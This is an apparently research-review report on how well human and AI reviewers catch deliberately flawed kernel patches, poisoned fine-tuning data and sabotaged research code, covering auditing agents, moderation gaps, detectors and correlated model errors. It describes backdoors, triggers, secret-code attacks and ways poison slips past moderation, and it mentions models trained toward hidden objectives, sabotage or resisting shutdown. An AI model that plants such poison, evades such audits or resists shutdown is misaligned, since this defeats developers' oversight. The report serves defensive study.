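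The dispute peaked in April 2021, when another member of the Minnesota group, Aditya Pakki, submitted some poor patches to the kernel based on the output of an experimental error-finding tool. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought they continued the experiment. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reported that Kroah-Hartman told colleagues to reject the university's patches by default and prepared to undo 190 earlier ones. Another 68 patches needed closer review.

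The suspicion was mistaken. The university said Pakki had acted in good faith, and the advisory board agreed within days. Machek, a kernel developer, later complained that the community had kept spreading inaccurate information about the university after that.

Kernel developers then reread 435 patches that the project had accepted from people connected with the university. They judged 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Another 25 had been wrong, but somebody had already fixed or removed them. So about 15% of the patches had passed the original review with faults, apparently without anyone trying to deceive the reviewers. These were faults of every kind, so the figure doesn't directly measure security flaws. Most of the patches that Kroah-Hartman had wanted to remove were fine, so suspicion of a contributor can also lead maintainers to remove far too much.

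Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April 2021, although a leading security conference had accepted it. They explained in a letter to the conference that they had experimented on the kernel community and wasted its time without permission, and that they did not want other researchers to copy their methods (Wu and Lu, 2021). They did not retract the claim that a disguised flaw could get past reviewers.

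### Why three patches don't give a detection rate

A review process that rejects only half of all flawed patches would still reject three out of three one time in eight. The usual 95% confidence interval for three rejections out of three is 29% to 100%. For one planted flaw noticed out of three, it is about 1% to 91%. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering research, also objected to the small sample and added that the paper doesn't report how many of its patches passed review.

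These intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they are valid only if the patches were a random sample of independent attempts. But the same two researchers chose all of them, using a tool that searched the code for suitable places. The one clear catch also depended on a maintainer happening to remember the 2019 patch.

Estimating a detection rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 patches. Sending that many in secret would have deceived volunteers on a much larger scale. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers explained that they hadn't asked for permission because maintainers would then have been on the lookout. This worry was reasonable, given how much asking reviewers to think about security improved detection in the Zurich experiments. But in their withdrawal letter, the researchers accepted that they should have gone to the community's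 leaders first. A few leaders could have approved the experiment without warning everyone who reviewed patches.

### Cases missing from the record

A malicious change becomes known only if it gets in and somebody later finds it, or if a reviewer rejects it and somebody realises that it was malicious. The record therefore leaves out changes that got in and that nobody has found, which makes reviewers look better than they are, as well as changes that reviewers rejected as ordinary bad code, which makes them look worse.

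Suppose reviewers reject a share *r* of malicious changes. Somebody recognises a share *a* of the rejected ones as malicious and makes them public, and a share *b* of the accepted ones eventually comes to light. Among known cases, the share that reviewers stopped will be

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

The share of publicly known malicious changes that reviewers stopped equals the true share they stopped only when stopped changes are as likely to become public as those that get in. If reviewers stop 70% of malicious changes, but 2% of those become public compared with 30% of the ones that get in, reviewers will appear to have stopped 13%. If they stop 20%, and half of those become public compared with 5% of the ones that get in, they will appear to have stopped 71%.

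Nobody knows *a* or *b*, but both could easily be small. Minnesota's patch 3 looked like a beginner's mistake to its reviewer, who, according to the board's report, tried to teach the apparently junior contributor how to fix it. If the researchers had not revealed their experiment, patches 3 and 4 would still look like two failed bug fixes among thousands of others.

Several of the known malicious changes that got in were discovered because the attacker had been careless. Freund might never have looked at XZ if the backdoor had been faster, and event-stream's attacker could have avoided the warning by using a newer function. Some attackers have presumably made no such mistake. The survival times in the table shouldn't be taken as typical, because they leave out changes that are still hidden.

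Even an incomplete record supports some conclusions. One case is enough to show that a malicious change can reach users of popular software and stay there for weeks. We also know that people can recognise malicious code by reading it, at least when the disguise is thin or something has already made them suspicious. In XZ and event-stream, people found the harmful code after noticing that software behaved oddly when it ran, which is a reason to use tests that don't rely on reading alone.

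It is harder to tell whether attackers avoid review because they fear it. Freedom to Tinker suggests that the 2003 intruder bypassed the approval process to keep it from catching the change. If so, review may deter people even when it doesn't catch them. But an attacker with a stolen password has no reason to submit anything for review, however poor the reviewers are.

### Trust in the contributor

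Open-source projects could hardly function if maintainers checked every contribution as though it came from an enemy. In an August 2020 email to Wu, which the University of Minnesota later published, Kroah-Hartman wrote that he trusted established contributors to be around to fix their mistakes, not to get everything right. He added that kernel maintainers did not re-review work that came through people they trusted, because they relied on those people to have reviewed it already.

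This works well for honest mistakes. But Jia Tan would have looked like a good contributor by that standard, after more than two years with XZ and plenty of ordinary maintenance work. The event-stream attacker needed much less of a reputation. Dominic Tarr (2018) wrote in *statement on event-stream compromise* that the newcomer had seemed to be trying to help. Tarr got nothing from maintaining the package and had shared publishing rights with others before, as many JavaScript developers did.

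Familiarity between author and reviewer was associated with better detection in the Chromium OS results, but those defects were accidental. A familiar name could make a reviewer less careful with a deliberate defect, and the attacks on XZ and event-stream both depended on trust. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

Reviewers also use the contributor's identity as a shortcut when they know nothing else about the person. Edge suggests that a university email address may have made maintainers less likely to look closely at a simple bug fix. The Minnesota affair made some maintainers more cautious. Guenter Roeck, a kernel developer quoted by Edge, said he had become much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he didn't know.

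Distrust has drawbacks too, as the researchers' accidental fifth patch shows. It was an attempt to fix a real bug, although the board considered the fix incomplete. The researchers submitted it under the name James Bond. By the time the responsible maintainer got to it, kernel developers had worked out that the name was false, and the maintainer ignored the patch.

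## How often do people and AI reviewers catch poisoned datasets?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch poisoned examples in a realistic fine-tuning dataset. The few human tests have used short texts, small groups of readers or unusually high proportions of poison, and readers missed a lot in every test. Researchers have tested AI reviewers more thoroughly. In the most extensive test, from October 2025, an auditing agent that could read the dataset and question the trained model detected 56% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. With the dataset alone, it detected 23%.

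### People reading the data

In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven students were asked to pick out suspect texts from pages that mixed ten poisoned texts with ten clean ones. They missed between 22% and 76% of the poisoned texts, depending on the kind of poison. This range excludes one kind that barely affected the trained model.

The texts were short extracts from film reviews. A reader can easily check every word of a one-line review, but one line gives little context for judging an odd phrase. Fine-tuning examples are often much longer. A single response may run to several paragraphs or a page of code, and someone with thousands to read will skim.

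The high proportion of poison probably helped the students. With ten poisoned items on every page, they had good reason to keep looking, and practice examples had shown them what to look for. Testing on half-poisoned pages also understates the problem of false alarms. If only 1% of items were poisoned, most flags would probably be wrong, and a reader who noticed this might flag fewer items and so catch less poison.

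The effect of using students as readers is harder to judge. They were paid native English speakers with no other connection to the research, and two warm-up exercises had made them familiar with the material, so they may have been more careful than a contractor who checks data all day. They weren't specialists, but specialists can miss poisoned text too. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), only two of six doctoral students in machine learning found the one poisoned text among 99 clean ones, though the researchers thought the test was too small to support any conclusion.

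*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning researchers on datasets closer to modern fine-tuning data. The prompts and responses look ordinary, but training on them gives a model an unrelated bad habit, such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. The researchers predicted the habit correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. If they recognised the habit in some trials and guessed in the rest, they recognised it in about 26% (0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63).

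These readers had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they knew from the question that the dataset would have some effect. But many of the datasets came from a search for data that readers wouldn't catch, so they may be harder to catch than most poisoned data. Data like this can also arise by accident. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset for teaching business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and this was discovered only after the model's release.

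### Teams that could search the data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of human reviewers to find it. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment can't show how much the data contributed.

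More games with more people would help, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that nobody can play the same game twice without knowing the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is nearly impossible. Anthropic had AI agents play instead. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%.

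Two kinds of tool were key to winning. Interpretability tools pick out concepts inside the model's computations, and semantic search looks through the training data for a meaning instead of an exact phrase. So the data did help the agents, at least in combination with a look inside the model. (Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.)

### What content moderation catches

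Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often screen the uploaded data with automated content moderation, which checks each example for violence, hate and other openly harmful material. This screening is much less effective when each example is harmless on its own.

Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini ran eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. The tool flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset had 10 poisoned examples among 990 harmless ones from HelpSteer, a public collection of prompts and responses. The tool missed all 10 but flagged some of the harmless ones, including a passage of musings about death. It flags 10.75% of HelpSteer overall, so it would have raised about 106 false alarms in this dataset. Deleting every flagged example would have slightly increased the proportion of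 poison, from 1% to 1.1%.

These figures show that passing moderation is weak evidence that a dataset is harmless if it comes from someone who knew it would be moderated. They aren't a general detection rate for moderation, because the researchers chose attacks that get past it.

Newer tools add AI judges. *Safactory* (2026) describes a kit of 23 checkers for fine-tuning data, covering 13 types of risk, from toxic language to leaked personal details. Many are language models instructed to look for one type of problem. Only one of the 23 has to process the entire dataset at once, so the kit mostly reviews examples one at a time.

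AI judges can be quite good at recognising known attacks and still miss new ones. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's moderation tool missed all the older types of attack. Recent models flagged most of those, but almost none of the data from the paper's own attack. The AI judges in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) failed even when they had been told what to look for.

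### How an auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues wanted a reviewer that could investigate a suspicion. Their auditing agent is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools and instructions to rate a fine-tuning job from 0 (minimal risk) to 10 (critical risk). The agent chooses which tools to use and in what order. It can:

- open examples from the dataset, one at a time;
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model, which reads it in chunks of 100 examples and copies out anything suspicious;
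- put the same question to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the answers;
- run a standard safety test of 330 harmful requests;
- adapt that test to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a phrase that might be a trigger;
- write and run computer code.

The researchers tested the agent on 8 harmful fine-tuning jobs and 5 harmless ones. The harmful jobs copied published attacks. Two tied the bad behaviour to a special instruction, two taught the model to converse in a secret code, and two used insecure code, one of them with a trigger. One used the HelpSteer mixture with 10 poisoned examples, and one used subliminal learning, in which lists of numbers pass on a trait. The harmless jobs used two general-purpose instruction datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

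The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows how often the agent's score for a harmful job was high enough to raise the alarm, at three tolerated rates of false alarms.

| Tools | Detection rate with no false positives | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
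| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Reading the dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Reading, questioning and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Reading, questioning and adapted safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

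These are rates for whole jobs, so they say nothing about how well the agent could clean a dataset by removing every poisoned example.

Reading the dataset was the most useful single tool. Questioning the models alone did hardly better than chance, because an agent that hasn't seen the data has little basis for choosing questions. For example, a model trained to comply with harmful requests in a secret code will usually refuse them in plain English. After reading a few training examples, the agent could sometimes work out the code, send an encoded request and decode the harmful reply. This gave it strong evidence, rather than just a vague suspicion about strange data, and explains why the adapted safety test helped so much more than questioning.

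The summary tool made up for how few examples the agent could open. A typical audit lasted about 20 turns, so an agent opening one example per turn would see only about 20. If it chose those 20 at random from 1,000 examples, 10 of them poisoned, it would have only an 18% chance of finding any of the poisoned ones. With the summary, the agent caught the HelpSteer mixture, which it mostly missed otherwise.

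### One false alarm in a hundred

In this test, a false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. The published figures for the full set of tools imply that 10 harmful audits scored 10 and another 80 scored 9, while one harmless audit scored 9 and none scored 10. If a score of 9 or higher raises the alarm, the agent flags 90 of the 160 harmful audits, or 56.2%. If the developer won't accept any false alarms, the cut-off must rise to 10 to exclude that one harmless audit, and the detection rate drops to 6.2%.

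The true false-alarm rate could also be much higher than the observed 1 in 100. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from nearly zero to about 5.4%, and even this is too narrow because the 100 audits covered only five datasets. Another harmless dataset on a sensitive subject could cause false alarms in most of its audits.

So the 56.2% figure is unreliable. The combination of reading, questioning and the adapted safety test looks more reliable, with 45.3% detection, no false alarms and the highest AUROC. Choosing the best of the researchers' nine combinations after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance. AUROC alone is a poor basis for choosing between combinations. Reading the dataset on its own had a higher AUROC than the full set of tools, 0.849 against 0.811, but less than half the detection rate at 1% false positives.

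Even if the actual false positive rate were 1%, a company with 10 malicious jobs among 10,000 would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 benign ones.

Pooling several audits may help. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit the same job independently, then gave their reports to a lead agent, which could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving a final score. All of them could read the data and question the models, but had no other tools. With no false positives allowed, the detection rate rose from 5.6% for a single agent to 49.4% for pooled audits. With a 5% false positive rate allowed, it rose only from 40.4% to 55.8%. This suggests that pooling mainly corrected for the occasional agent that gave a harmless job a very high score.

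Auditing adds little to the cost of fine-tuning. A single audit with these two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average. Ten audits and a lead agent would cost more than $10, still a small part of the total.

### What the agent missed, and what it flagged wrongly

Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect. When the agent did flag it, it often did so for a doubtful reason, because it took the instruction to reply only with numbers as an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. Among the secret codes, the agent did better with a simple letter substitution than with a code that required tracking word order over a longer passage.

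The insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest risk scores. The researchers suspect that Sonnet 4's training data included descriptions of this kind of backdoor. If so, the detection rate for famous attacks overstates how well the agent would detect unfamiliar ones. All eight attacks came from published work, although the instructions didn't tell the agent what to look for.

Some of the false alarms were reasonable. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The insecure code meant for teaching could give an attacker usable exploits. But the agent's high scores for the protein dataset seem to be a plain error, since it mistook the contents for false medical information. Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a persistent agent with enough tools can probably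 get harmful output from a model that was not poisoned.

The false positive rate therefore depends partly on what counts as harmless. A company trying to identify malicious customers should count the Kashmiri model as harmless, but one deciding whether the model is safe to release might find the warning useful.

Detection also varied by AI model. OpenAI's o3, limited to reading and questioning, detected 16.6% at 1% false positives, slightly less than Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, correctly gave harmless jobs low scores but could rarely draw out the harmful behaviour. The researchers didn't use Anthropic's larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with secret codes and some dangerous subjects.

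### Newer models in 2026

These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones have had mixed results. On the 64 datasets where machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, a frontier model did so in 86%. After the same correction for guessing, the model recognised the side effect about 72% of the time, compared with 26% for the researchers. This is the clearest evidence that AI can now predict the side effects of training data better than specialists can. But Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better at this, so the next generation won't necessarily do better.

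*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers a harder task, which was to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a specific failing, such as deception or flattery. The reviewers saw 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the model and a definition of the failing. The researchers scored the estimates by training the models and measuring the resulting changes with multiple-choice questions.

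Most reviewers did little better than chance. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at the top. On a version of the test where guessing would score 50%, Anthropic's Fable 5 got 51.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8%.

Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.849 from the dataset alone, but this doesn't show that it reads data better than these models, because it only had to tell a harmful job from a harmless one. A reviewer can recognize that a dataset is bad and still be wrong about whether it will make one model deceptive and another merely sycophantic.

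A more structured method supports this reading. Chen, Lee and colleagues had an auditing agent search all 1,000 examples in each dataset and write a short report on any corrupting patterns. An AI model then used the report to score how coherently the data would push the model being trained towards each failing. A simple statistical formula combined these scores with how often the failing had appeared after earlier training runs and how prone the model being trained already was to it. This raised the AUROC to 0.80.

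The formula relied almost entirely on a dataset's highest score across all failings, so the best predictor of a specific problem was how bad the data looked in general. This is encouraging because reviewers usually only need to decide whether to train on a dataset, without predicting the exact consequences.

The same scores also helped an AI filter find harmful examples that it had missed without them and that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data had also missed. The benefit after training was less clear. When Chen, Lee and colleagues removed the flagged examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, the resulting models usually gave better answers to the multiple-choice questions, but in simulated conversations they behaved about the same as models trained on the full dataset.

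Other recent work tests how well auditing agents do without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audit them. The agent identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting with the models, and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which used another AI model to generate a wide variety of prompts.

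The agent had an easier job than a reviewer would in practice, because it could submit ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour, so it could not wrongly flag a clean model. Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to catch than models that had learned it from example conversations, which are the usual form of fine-tuning data.

In a small test by Treutlein and colleagues, a person working with an auditing agent caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, Anthropic hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and five models are too few to reliably estimate how often such audits succeed.

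### Tracing a bad answer back to its examples

Some detectors don't try to understand the data at all. They look for statistical traces of poison, and one way to do this is to work backwards from what the model has learned. An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. For a model trained on *N* examples, removing one of them would change the model's internal numbers by roughly

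(1/*N*) *H*⁻¹*g*,

where *g* is the gradient of the error on that example (the direction in which the error rises fastest) and *H* describes how the total error curves around the model's current settings. Multiplying this change by the gradient of the error on a test question then shows how much the example matters for the model's answer to that question. Calculating *H* exactly would be hopeless for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

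Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, turned this into a search for poison in four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Estimate the influence of every training example on the model's answers to a set of test questions.
3. Reverse the meaning of the test questions, for instance by putting "Not:" in front of a film review, and estimate the influences again.
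4. Flag the examples whose influence is strong both times and hasn't changed direction.

The idea is that an ordinary example teaches the model about meaning. If an enthusiastic review pushes the model towards the answer "positive", it should push the model away from that answer when the question is reversed. A poisoned example teaches the model to give a fixed answer whenever the trigger appears, whatever the rest of the text means, so its influence should stay the same.

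When the method used just one way of reversing the questions, only 23 of the 653 examples it flagged were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Li had also picked test questions in which the trigger words were common, which a developer who didn't know the trigger could not have done.

Combining six ways of rewriting the questions worked far better. In a test with 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned, one version caught all 33 and raised 17 false alarms. A stricter version, which flagged an example only if different types of rewriting agreed, caught 91% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms.

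These figures are excellent, but they come from models that are very small by current standards. The main test used T5-small, and the calculation still took up to four hours for 1,000 examples on a data-centre chip. On the somewhat larger TinyLlama, Li ran short of memory and had to go back to a simpler version of the method. With 5% of the data poisoned, that version caught all the poisoned examples but flagged about 85% of the dataset. Its precision was 5.9%, compared with about 5% for flagging examples at random.

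The method also needs questions whose meaning can be reversed, and it is unclear how to do this for a question about keeping basil fresh. Film reviews are easy to reverse because they are either good or bad. The school mathematics problems that Li tried next were harder, and 15 of the 100 most suspicious examples were poisoned. Removing all 100 did stop the backdoor from working, so a detector with poor precision can still be useful if the developer has data to spare.

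### Looking for responses that resemble one another

Comparing the responses directly is cheaper and doesn't require training on the suspect data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, assume that a backdoor has to produce some particular output, so the poisoned responses will resemble one another more than ordinary responses do. Their detector works as follows:

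1. A small separate model, called the reference model, writes its own response to every prompt in the dataset.
2. The detector splits each recorded response into sentences and counts how many pairs of neighbouring words also occur in the reference model's response. If any sentence has too little in common with it, the example counts as suspicious.
3. The detector converts each suspicious response into a list of numbers, one for each word. A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that response and rare in the others.
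4. A standard clustering method sorts the suspicious responses into groups with similar numbers.
5. The detector treats the most loosely packed group as harmless and flags all the others.

In tests on Chinese-to-English translations, the comparison with the reference model caught nearly all the poison but also flagged 11% to 15% of the harmless examples, mostly because a sentence can be translated in many ways. Clustering then separated the awkward translations from the poisoned ones. In the main tests, with 1% to 5% poison, the full detector caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms.

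The detector was less reliable when poison was scarce. In one test on 10,000 translations with 1% poison, the detection rate fell to 65.4%, although it was about 99% for two other triggers at the same proportion. The detector also flagged 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples in three clean datasets, presumably because it has to treat some group as poisoned whenever it sorts the responses into more than one. Developers can't know in advance whether a dataset is poisoned, so they can't rely on the false positive rate of zero.

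The tests were also easy for the detector because the poisoned responses were obvious, even when the triggers were subtle. In the published examples, each poisoned response is a normal translation followed by the same rude sentence, "Get out of my way!" Anyone who read a few would notice. The detector's main advantage over a human reader is that it can check an entire dataset without fatigue.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best for tasks with a more or less correct answer, such as translation. For an open question, the reference model's response and a good recorded one may share hardly any words, and the first stage would then flag nearly everything as suspicious.

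The same researchers also tested GraCeFul, a rival to their own method and the basis of the one checker in *Safactory* that has to process the whole dataset. GraCeFul clusters examples by their gradients instead of their words. It detected 34% to 100% of poisoned examples, depending on the trigger and the dataset, and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of harmless translations and 17% to 21% of harmless answers in a question-answering dataset. The researchers may not have got the best results out of a competing method, but its detection rate varied so widely that developers should test such a checker on their own kind of data before relying on it.

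Influence functions and clustering both depend on poisoned examples resembling one another. The forty hotel recommendations imagined earlier would share the name of a chain and perhaps nothing else, and neither method has been tested on data like that.

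## Do AI reviewers miss the same things as human reviewers?

AI reviewers miss some of the same things as human reviewers. When people and AI models searched the same research code for sabotage, both found programming errors far more easily than bad choices of method. But the people could see an AI model's audit, which may explain some of the similarity. Other, indirect evidence suggests that AI reviewers rarely overlook the textbook flaws that many people miss, but easily change their verdicts when someone rewords the request.

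Detection rates don't show whether AI and human reviewers miss the same things. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of poisoned examples may miss the same 40% or mostly different ones, and adding a second reviewer helps much more if the misses differ.

### People and models with the same code

A 2026 benchmark uses nine machine-learning research codebases. Each has an honest version, which reproduces the original paper's main finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which reach a different conclusion. Reviewers received the paper and one version of the code, which had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and listed up to five fixes, starting with the most likely.

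The AI reviewers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human reviewers had 15 minutes with the paper and 105 minutes with the code. They could use AI models throughout and also received an audit by GPT-5.2.

| Reviewer | AUROC | Right fix listed first | Right fix among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI assistance | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

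With only nine codebases, the differences in the last two columns could easily be luck. The gap in AUROC is larger, but part of it comes from how people used the probability scale. For example, if one person gives honest code 60% and sabotaged code 80%, while another gives them 20% and 40%, each can tell the two apart perfectly. But pooling their answers lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the first person's honest code scores higher than the second person's sabotaged code. The human reviewers did differ in this way, whereas each model used the scale fairly consistently.

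Human and AI reviewers both did better on errors of logic, such as a mistake in the code or mathematics, than on questionable design choices, such as an unsuitable setting or choice of data. Gemini's five suggestions almost always included the right fix for a logic error. For four of the design sabotages, every type of reviewer included the right fix less than 20% of the time. The benchmark's creators think omissions are the hardest to catch, because a reviewer has to notice that the paper never mentions an important choice.

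Reviewers often found it easier to spot something odd than to tell whether it was sabotage, because real research code is full of strange choices made in good faith. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human reviewers tended to be too suspicious and mostly gave probabilities of sabotage above 50%. Claude tended to accept oddities as reasonable, and often stayed below 50% even when one of its suggested fixes was correct.

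The benchmark can't show how much human and AI errors overlap when the two work independently. The human reviewers said they relied heavily on AI models to understand the code and find the sabotage, so they could have repeated the models' mistakes. Some also thought the models were poor judges of research design, which suggests that people might contribute something the models don't. Testing this would require human reviewers who examine the code before seeing any AI output.

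### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of poisoned examples, and the developer investigates anything that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the examples, so together they catch 84%. If they always miss the same examples, together they catch 60%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

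*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | At least one catches | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 30% |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 60% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the developer would do better with a weaker second reviewer whose misses were independent of the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer missed 60% of the poison, the two together would still catch 76%. Two reviewers can together catch more than 84% if the second is especially good at finding what the first one misses.

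Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless examples, together they will flag 19% if their false alarms are independent and 14.5% if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5. Reviewers that make similar mistakes therefore catch less together, but they also waste less of the developer's time on false alarms.

Misses can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common. If half of the poisoned examples are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%, then each reviewer misses 40% overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 1% of the easy examples and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of the total. Together they would catch 75%, instead of the 84% they would catch if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation between their misses is about 0.38. The sabotaged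 codebases had a similar split between easy logic errors and hard design choices, so human and AI misses would probably have overlapped even without the shared audit.

### Different models, similar mistakes

A second opinion from another company's model may be less independent than a developer would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

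Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the company. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had publicly described a connection between them, but a developer who bought reviews from both would in effect have one reviewer.

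*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even across developers. It used a different measure, which corrects for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. For two equally accurate reviewers who give yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest version of this measure equals the correlation *r* above.

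Kim and colleagues' 60%, however, is how often models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not a value of *r*. A reviewer who misses a poisoned example, by contrast, can only be wrong in one way. Errors in the answer key could also make models look more alike than they are, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. The questions resembled school and university exams, which may be a poor guide to reviewing code or data.

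A little evidence comes from code itself. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave AI models 100 short programs with one security flaw each. Five commercial models missed between 4% and 11% of the flaws. In three programs, at least three of these models missed the same flaw, ten times the roughly 0.3 programs expected if their misses had been independent. One of these three flaws depended on the program's state changing between a check and the action that followed, another on how long a password check took, and the third on how several permission rules combined.

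Human reviewers may have different weak spots from models. In Chromium OS, reviewers were good at catching flaws caused by poorly coordinated processes, a family that includes Thornton's changing-state flaw, but bad at catching unchecked input. Thornton's commercial models caught 89% to 100% of injection flaws, depending on the programming language, and those flaws result from unchecked input. This weakly suggests that a person and a model might complement each other better than two models would, but the code and instructions were different, and the evidence for the models' weakness comes from a single program.

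Even AI reviewers differ considerably from one another in what they miss. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* reports that combining the scores of several AI monitors worked well for detecting sabotaged machine-learning code, though deliberately poor work was harder to detect.

Similar mistakes also cause problems when one model reviews another's work. Goel and colleagues asked AI judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key, and the judges were more generous to models that resembled them. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41% against 51%). If developers use closely related models to write and review training data, the reviewer will probably accept some errors that it would have made itself.

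A model can still recognise many of its own errors when someone asks it to look. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed flawed code that they had written and flagged 70 of 89 programs, or 79%. They evidently had the knowledge to avoid most of those flaws but didn't apply it when writing, much like the Zurich reviewers who noticed flaws only when asked to look. (All 89 programs were flawed, so the test didn't measure false alarms.)

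### How context changes an AI reviewer's verdict

Code reviewers usually know who wrote a change and why they have been asked to read it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information sways AI models, using 435 vulnerable functions from real C and C++ programs and 435 harmless counterparts. The code stayed the same while a sentence or two of the prompt changed. Some prompts named either a security expert or a new junior developer as the author. Others emphasized either the delays caused by false alarms or the damage a missed flaw can do. A third kind of prompt included a claim that an automated analysis had already marked the code safe or vulnerable.

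The table shows the changes in detection rate and false positive rate, in percentage points, for four of the eight models when the prompt changed from reassuring to alarming. The change in detection rate is before each slash, and the change in false positive rate is after it.

| Change in the prompt | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a junior, not an expert | +18 / +18 | −4 / −6 | −1 / −2 | +4 / +3 |
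| Stresses missed flaws, not false alarms | +35 / +37 | +21 / +22 | +14 / +19 | +20 / +21 |
| Earlier verdict was vulnerable, not safe | +41 / +45 | −9 / −11 | +28 / +32 | +4 / +5 |

The wording about consequences affected every model in the expected direction. Compared with a neutral prompt, a reminder that false alarms cause delays lowered the detection rate by 25 points on average, while a warning about missed flaws hardly changed it. A developer who complains about false alarms to an AI reviewer could therefore cause it to miss more flaws. Some of the other cues shifted GPT-5.2 in the opposite direction to the one they suggested, and it flagged less code when told that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable.

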